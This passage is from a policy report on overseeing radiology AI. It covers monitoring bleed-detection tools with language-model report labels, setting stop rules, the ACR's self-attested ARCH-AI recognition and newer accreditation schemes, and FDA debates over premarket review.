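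The radiologists could not classify 236 of these reports (14%) because the wording was ambiguous or incomplete. For example, if the impression was only "no change", they could not tell whether the patient had a bleed. On the remaining 1,490 reports, the best-performing model, Llama 3.3, found 85% of the reported bleeds, and 78% of its positive labels were correct. Several models incorrectly labeled scalp bruising as bleeding inside the skull.

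These figures understate the models' accuracy on ordinary reports, because most of the reviewed cases were disagreements. An earlier study by Rohren and colleagues, summarized by Flanders and colleagues, covered 332,809 head CTs from 37 practices. In a random sample of 200 scans that the AI had flagged, the language model missed only one reported bleed, and no report was ambiguous. The team had already refined its prompt on a set of reports. Together, the studies suggest that labels are reliable for clearly worded reports but much less reliable for disputed cases, which a practice most needs to understand. Newer language models probably make fewer mistakes, but they can't identify a finding that the radiologist left out of the report.

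Flanders and colleagues also found that the detector's apparent performance depended on which models supplied the labels. They scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The same detector on the same scans scored 0.522 with GPT-4o's labels and 0.571 with the majority vote of all nine models. A site's trend could therefore shift if a registry changed its language model or prompt, even if the AI tool stayed the same. A practice that sees a sudden change in results at many sites at once should ask the ACR whether the labeling has changed.

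### Finding the cause of a fall

Coombs and colleagues advise practices to review concordance, incidence and the stability of the tool's inputs every month, and to set thresholds that trigger a review of cases. In their example, a scanner software upgrade lowers a tool's concordance. The practice filters the results by scanner and software version, finds that the fall began with the upgrade, and discusses possible adjustments with its imaging IT staff and the AI vendor. It documents each action and the outcome.

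Filtering matters because an overall rate can hide a local problem. Suppose a hospital performs 1,000 head scans a month, 300 of them on a recently upgraded scanner. Concordance drops from 90% to 80% on that scanner and stays at 90% on the others. The hospital's overall rate falls only to 87%, which might not trigger a review. The upgraded scanner's own rate has a confidence interval of about 75% to 84%, well below the earlier 90%.

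The association with the upgrade doesn't establish that the upgrade was the cause. Radiologists may have adopted a new report template in the same month, or a routing rule may have started sending the AI different examinations. Reading the discordant cases can separate these explanations. If the new false alarms all show the same streak across the image, the scanner is the likely cause. The tool doesn't need fixing if the AI was right and the label was wrong.

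In the 1,000-scan example, 102 cases are discordant. The AI missed a reported bleed in only 4 of them, so the practice can review all 4. It may have time to review only a sample of the other 98, which the AI flagged but which had no reported bleed. These deserve some priority too, because any bleed that the radiologist missed may require a call to the patient.

A practice can also look for drift without using reports. FAMOS tracked changes in the images entering the AI tools and in the tools' output scores. It found a small share of unusual X-rays, mostly with image quality problems that staff could correct, and few shifts in the scores. These checks can give early warning when reports arrive late or their wording is unclear, but they can't show whether the tool's answers are right.

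### Deciding when to stop

The practice parameter is more specific than ARCH-AI about monitoring. The ACR preview calls for continuous monitoring, with periodic reports on accuracy, drift, performance in patient subgroups and whether routing rules are working. Practices should also log when radiologists accept, reject or override an AI result. A falling override rate could be an early sign that radiologists trust the tool more, whether or not it has improved. The preview also recommends that practices submit results to a registry such as Assess-AI or benchmark against one.

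If an AI tool may have contributed to harm, the practice should review the case with its radiologists and consider whether it needs to file a medical device report. It should also decide in advance who has the authority to take a tool offline, so that a radiologist who notices a serious failure at night doesn't have to wait for a committee.

A stop rule states what result will lead the practice to suspend a tool. The preview suggests that practices consider specific stop rules for children, based on a significant decline in performance, repeated routing errors, or a persistently high rate of overrides, but it sets no numerical thresholds. The ACR's 2026 announcement says that both ARCH-AI and the practice parameter guide sites on stop rules, among other areas. However, the attestation criteria don't mention stop rules and require only policies for monitoring and withdrawing tools.

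A practice could set a rule to suspend a bleeding detector if it misses 5 or more bleeds in a batch of 20 that radiologists have reported. A tool whose sensitivity is still 90% would fail about 4% of batches, while one whose sensitivity has dropped to 60% would fail about 95%. At a practice with 300 head CTs a month and the prevalence in the example, a batch takes about six weeks to collect. A smaller practice would wait longer, so it should review each missed bleed as it occurs.

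Suspending a triage tool returns its scans to the ordinary reading queue. The preview advises practices to plan for working without AI and to tell the people affected when a tool is down. Telling them is especially important if emergency physicians have come to expect the tool's flags. Before restoring the tool, the practice should repeat its acceptance test on scans from the equipment and software version that caused the problem.

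## What recognition proves, compared with accreditation and other assurance

ARCH-AI recognition supports only the claim that a practice has processes for managing AI, and the evidence for that is the practice's own statement. A patient who sees the badge in a waiting room could take it to mean that an outsider has checked those processes or that the AI works well. Coombs and colleagues accurately describe the program as recognizing organizations that "attest" to having the right controls. But the ACR markets the program on its *ARCH-AI* web page as one that "ensures radiology facilities are using AI safely and effectively," which a signed statement cannot do.

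Suppose the Stockholm hospital had bought the bleeding detector that missed 39% of bleeds. It could have set up a governance group, listed the tool in its inventory, tested it on local scans and measured that poor sensitivity. The group could then have accepted the tool anyway, because radiologists read every scan. The hospital could have signed the attestation truthfully, and an outside reviewer could have confirmed every step. The board would learn how many bleeds the tool misses only from the test result.

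### What to ask for beyond the badge

The ACR has a separate badge for practices that take part in Assess-AI, its monitoring registry. A practice that displays both badges has done more than one that has only registered, but the Assess-AI badge indicates participation, not good results.

A payer or board that wants more assurance can borrow a requirement from the ACR's Diagnostic Imaging Center of Excellence program. The ACR's *Guidance on Evaluating Advanced Criteria* accepts AI monitoring as evidence if the center has accountable oversight and documents its review of cases where the AI and the radiologist agreed or disagreed. Using AI without ongoing performance monitoring does not count. A payer could write the same requirement into a contract with an ARCH-AI practice and ask for the acceptance test results. A board could also have a radiologist from another health system reread a sample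 of scans.

Patients have less leverage, but they can ask whether AI processed their scan, what it was meant to detect, and whether a radiologist also read the whole examination.

### Why the ACR began with attestation

The ACR could not have begun with accreditation, because its own rules require a practice parameter for a technology before it can accredit facilities that use it, and imaging AI had none until May 2026. *The Road Map for ACR Practice Accreditation for Radiology Artificial Intelligence* (Larson, Bhargavan-Chatfield and colleagues, 2025) gave two further conditions, according to Radiology Business. Enough practices must already use the technology to show what level of performance is appropriate, and there must be enough experts to review their peers. In the meantime, ARCH-AI gave practices something to work with and the ACR experience on which to base a stricter program.

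Coombs and colleagues also make a case for ARCH-AI based on cost, calling it a "cost-efficient path" to demonstrating responsible practice. A practice new to AI can use the criteria as a checklist without preparing for an inspection. Even if no outsider reads the resulting records at first, they may later help the practice show that it took reasonable care.

Flexible criteria also suit a field in which a two-radiologist clinic and a university hospital may run the same software. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, came to a similar view when it designed its own AI certification. William Walders, its chief digital officer, told Healthcare Dive that it first considered prescribing who should sit on a governance group, but dropped the idea because the chief operating officer of a small hospital sometimes also does maintenance work, such as fixing the boiler.

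A single pass mark for all tools would also be hard to defend, because a sensitivity that is acceptable in a triage tool could be dangerous in a tool used to rule out bleeding.

### Objections to the program

The ACR itself has made a good argument against relying on self-attestation, though it was writing about manufacturers. In comments to the FDA on a proposal to ease premarket review, the ACR (2026) warned that companies might choose the wrong regulatory category for their own products, by accident or on purpose. It asked the agency to verify their choices and called for random audits of how manufacturers monitor their devices after sale.

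ARCH-AI's published criteria include no comparable check on practices. A lighter check is justified for practices than for manufacturers, because a practice's mistake reaches only its own patients rather than every hospital that buys a device. But that is a weak reason to have no check at all when the badge is supposed to reassure the public. Auditing even two or three recognized health systems a year would give the others a reason to keep their files in order.

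The lack of thresholds is easier to defend, for the reasons above, but the ACR could ask for more without setting thresholds itself. It could require each practice to write down its own pass mark before testing a tool and to report the date it last re-evaluated the tool. Neither would be difficult for a small practice.

The work the attestation requires is a heavier burden. In the same comments, the ACR told the FDA that radiology providers receive no dedicated payment for validating or monitoring AI. It wrote that large institutions may be able to absorb the cost, but most practices, particularly small and community ones, will rely on manufacturers' assurances. The ACR was worried about devices that might skip FDA review, but a practice that signs the ARCH-AI attestation takes on much the same work. The badge may therefore reflect a practice's budget as well as its care. A small practice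 without the badge that uses one well-chosen tool cautiously could be safer than a recognized health system with 30 tools.

The ACR's several roles also create a conflict of interest. It represents radiologists, writes the criteria for their practices, awards the badge and charges for the registry that the criteria require them to join. When it launched ARCH-AI, it promoted Assess-AI as a way to meet the program's standards. In its 2026 comments, it asked the FDA to let manufacturers distribute devices exempted from premarket review only to sites that had agreed by contract to join a national registry, and it named Assess-AI, a voluntary service, as an example.

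The concern is about incentives, and it would apply even if every practice deserved its badge. The ACR's request also left room for competitors, since it referred to any qualified third-party registry. The ACR could do the same in ARCH-AI by accepting any registry that meets published requirements.

### The move to accreditation

Accreditation would add the outside check that ARCH-AI lacks. The ACR has run accreditation programs since 1966, starting with radiation oncology. For accreditation, peers evaluate areas such as staff qualifications, equipment, image quality and whether a facility follows its policies. More than 37,000 practices and pieces of imaging equipment have earned ACR accreditation, according to Tessa Cook, who chairs the college's informatics commission.

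Larson and colleagues presented ARCH-AI as a precursor to an accreditation program, which they hoped to launch in about 2027. Becker's Hospital Review's *American College of Radiology to establish AI accreditation program* reported that they expected the ACR Council, the college's policymaking body, to approve it in spring 2027. The work has moved a little faster. In May 2026 the Council approved what Cook called the "exploration and development" of AI accreditation, and the ACR announced the program on December 1.

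The program will assess governance, security and privacy, technical integration, local acceptance testing, staff training and continuous monitoring, according to Imaging Technology News. It will also cover some AI that the FDA does not regulate as a medical device, which the ARCH-AI criteria do not address. Cook called the program an "independent way" for facilities to show their commitment to oversight. The reviewers will be independent of the facility, but the ACR will write the standard and grant the approval, so the conflict of interest will remain.

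ARCH-AI continues for now. The program that may replace it is due to start in early 2027 with only ten pilot sites, so the two will probably run side by side for some time. A payer that mentions ARCH-AI in a contract should allow for its replacement.

No facility has been through the pilots yet, so there is no record of how strict the reviewers are or how many applicants fail. Much of the program's value will depend on whether reviewers examine test results or only policies, and whether a facility can pass with a tool that performs badly. Payers will also want to know whether accredited sites must send data to Assess-AI, how often reviewers return, and what happens to a facility that stops monitoring between reviews.

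### URAC, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI

Two other US bodies already assess how healthcare organizations manage AI. One is URAC, which accredits organizations from small pharmacies to multistate insurers and has separate AI tracks for users and developers. Its program evaluates risk management, business management and performance monitoring, according to Fierce Healthcare's *URAC starts AI accreditation for users and developers of health AI*. URAC told the outlet that accreditation means someone independent has audited the organization.

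URAC says its accreditation confirms that an organization meets URAC's process and governance standards, but "does not certify" that an AI system is safe or effective. The ARCH-AI badge would be better with a similar statement. By September 4, 2026, URAC had accredited eight organizations, in fields such as pharmacy, virtual mental health care and independent medical review. It did not name radiology among those fields.

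The Joint Commission launched its voluntary Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare certification in June 2026. It covers governance, data management, risk and bias, performance monitoring, and transparency and training, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. It does not validate individual products. Fierce Healthcare reported that any healthcare organization could apply, but Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* described a program for hospitals and health systems, so an independent imaging practice would need to confirm its eligibility before planning to apply.

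Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey network, announced on July 29 that it was the first health system to earn the certification. The certification covers AI across an organization, so it may reveal little about the radiology department. Walders told Healthcare Dive that each organization decides which of its devices need AI governance. He thinks a CT scanner "probably" does and a washing machine does not.

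The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit with about 3,000 member organizations, works with the Joint Commission but does not award the certificate. It publishes playbooks with suggested controls, tools and examples, which hospitals can use to prepare for certification.

| Scheme | Subject | Who examines it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH-AI | Processes for imaging AI | The practice itself | Open since June 2024 |
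| ACR AI Accreditation | Processes for imaging AI, including some unregulated software | The ACR | Ten pilot sites due in early 2027 |
| URAC accreditation | Processes of AI users and developers | URAC | Eight organizations by September |
| Joint Commission certification | Processes for AI across an organization | The Joint Commission | First health system in July |

All four schemes assess an organization's processes rather than any particular AI tool. A hospital without any of them can still buy and use cleared AI, so the consequences of failing a review are mostly reputational unless a payer or board adds others. In mammography, by contrast, federal law requires facilities to be accredited.

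### The federal dispute

CHAI once hoped to build a national network of assurance labs that would vet AI before hospitals used it. The Biden administration leaned toward this kind of industry-led assurance because the FDA was short of staff and money, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition* reported that CHAI had certified two labs by the time the Trump administration turned against the idea.

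In October 2025 Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), told Politico that CHAI did not speak for the government. He called it a potential "cartel" that could pressure startups to join in order to compete. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, replied that its members include startups and smaller providers, according to KFF Health News' *HHS Declares Coalition For Health AI Won't Squeeze Out The Startups*.

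O'Neill and Marty Makary, writing as FDA commissioner, set out the policy in *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*, published in the Washington Examiner. HHS would not let any nonprofit or company act as a regulator with implicit government backing, and would not make taxpayers fund assurance labs. They welcomed suggestions for best practices. ARCH-AI fits that policy as long as it remains voluntary. The ACR's later request for compulsory registry participation fits less well, because granting it would give a private body a role in deciding which sites could receive a device.

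At the same time, the FDA (2025) asked for public comments, due by December 1, on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use and detect changes. The ACR stressed local acceptance testing, governance and continuous monitoring in its response. The American Hospital Association asked the agency to focus on higher-risk devices and address hospitals' shortage of resources, 24x7 reported.

Manufacturers usually obtain FDA clearance through the 510(k) process, by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In October 2025 a consultancy petitioned the FDA on behalf of Harrison.ai, a radiology AI company, to exempt several types of detection, diagnosis and triage software from this process. According to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, the exemption would have let a company with an earlier clearance add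 new capabilities without a new application if it met postmarket requirements.

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) acknowledged the problems that the petition described but opposed the exemption. So did CHAI, which argued that FDA review filters out weak algorithms, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices from premarket*. The ACR listed ten changes that it wanted if the FDA granted the petition, including a public summary for each exempted device and a requirement that the company's earlier clearance be for the same type of device.

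On April 1, 2026, the FDA rejected arguments for a 510(k) exemption for radiology AI. The agency had reviewed every device cleared under one product code over several years, as Carey reported in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. Reviewers had put every application on hold at some point, partly because of problems with performance tests or results, even though many of the companies had earlier authorizations.

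The agency also rejected the petition's claim that radiologists readily notice when such software goes wrong. An individual patient's true diagnosis may not be available before an AI error leads to a misdiagnosis. A physician often needs a biopsy to tell whether the AI was right about a suspicious mammogram.

By this reasoning, local monitoring under ARCH-AI cannot fully replace a premarket test against verified diagnoses, because it mostly compares the AI with radiologists' reports. The FDA suggested that manufacturers instead use predetermined change control plans, in which the agency reviews specified future changes in advance. A practice whose vendor has such a plan may receive new versions without a new clearance, so it becomes more important to record the version and date in its inventory.

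### Who should carry the burden

Hospitals have to do some of the testing themselves. Only they can find out whether their routing rules select the right scans and whether their radiologists act on a tool's flags, and they can switch the tool off the same day they find a problem. Accuracy is harder for them to measure, because a small community hospital could need years to collect as many bleeds as the 176 in the Stockholm study.

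Ten hospitals of Stockholm's size could collect that many in about two weeks, which is a strong argument for shared assurance. Their pooled results could also show how a tool performs on a particular scanner or on thin subdural bleeds. In August 2026, twelve US health systems that together care for nearly 20 million patients a year formed a consortium with Aidoc and promised to share evidence and lessons about governance (*Healthcare Systems, Aidoc Create Diagnostic AI Consortium*, Imaging Technology News, 2026). The consortium could produce valuable data, but Aidoc has a commercial interest in the results. O'Neill's worry about cartels is also reasonable wherever large hospitals and companies set the terms for smaller ones.

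Regulators can keep a bad product off the market, which protects patients at practices that will never test it themselves. The holds on those applications suggest that FDA reviewers do find problems. The agency is much weaker at finding them after a sale. Its database of device problems depends on people filing reports, and the ACR pointed out that a radiologist who disagrees with an AI result rarely interrupts work to file one.

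Vendors earn money from the tools, know how they trained them and can fix them, so it is fair to ask them to pay for much of the monitoring. But they should not grade their own products. The FDA objected to the petition partly because manufacturers would have judged the risk of their own devices and decided what monitoring was proportionate.

The ACR's proposal to connect devices to an independent registry would divide the work sensibly, provided that vendors cover the fees and practices can choose between registries. The registry would measure accuracy across many sites, and each practice would check its own routing, equipment and users. A small practice could then meet the ARCH-AI criteria without acting as a test laboratory. HHS has asked how it could use regulation, reimbursement and research to speed up AI adoption, and one way would be to pay practices for those local checks.
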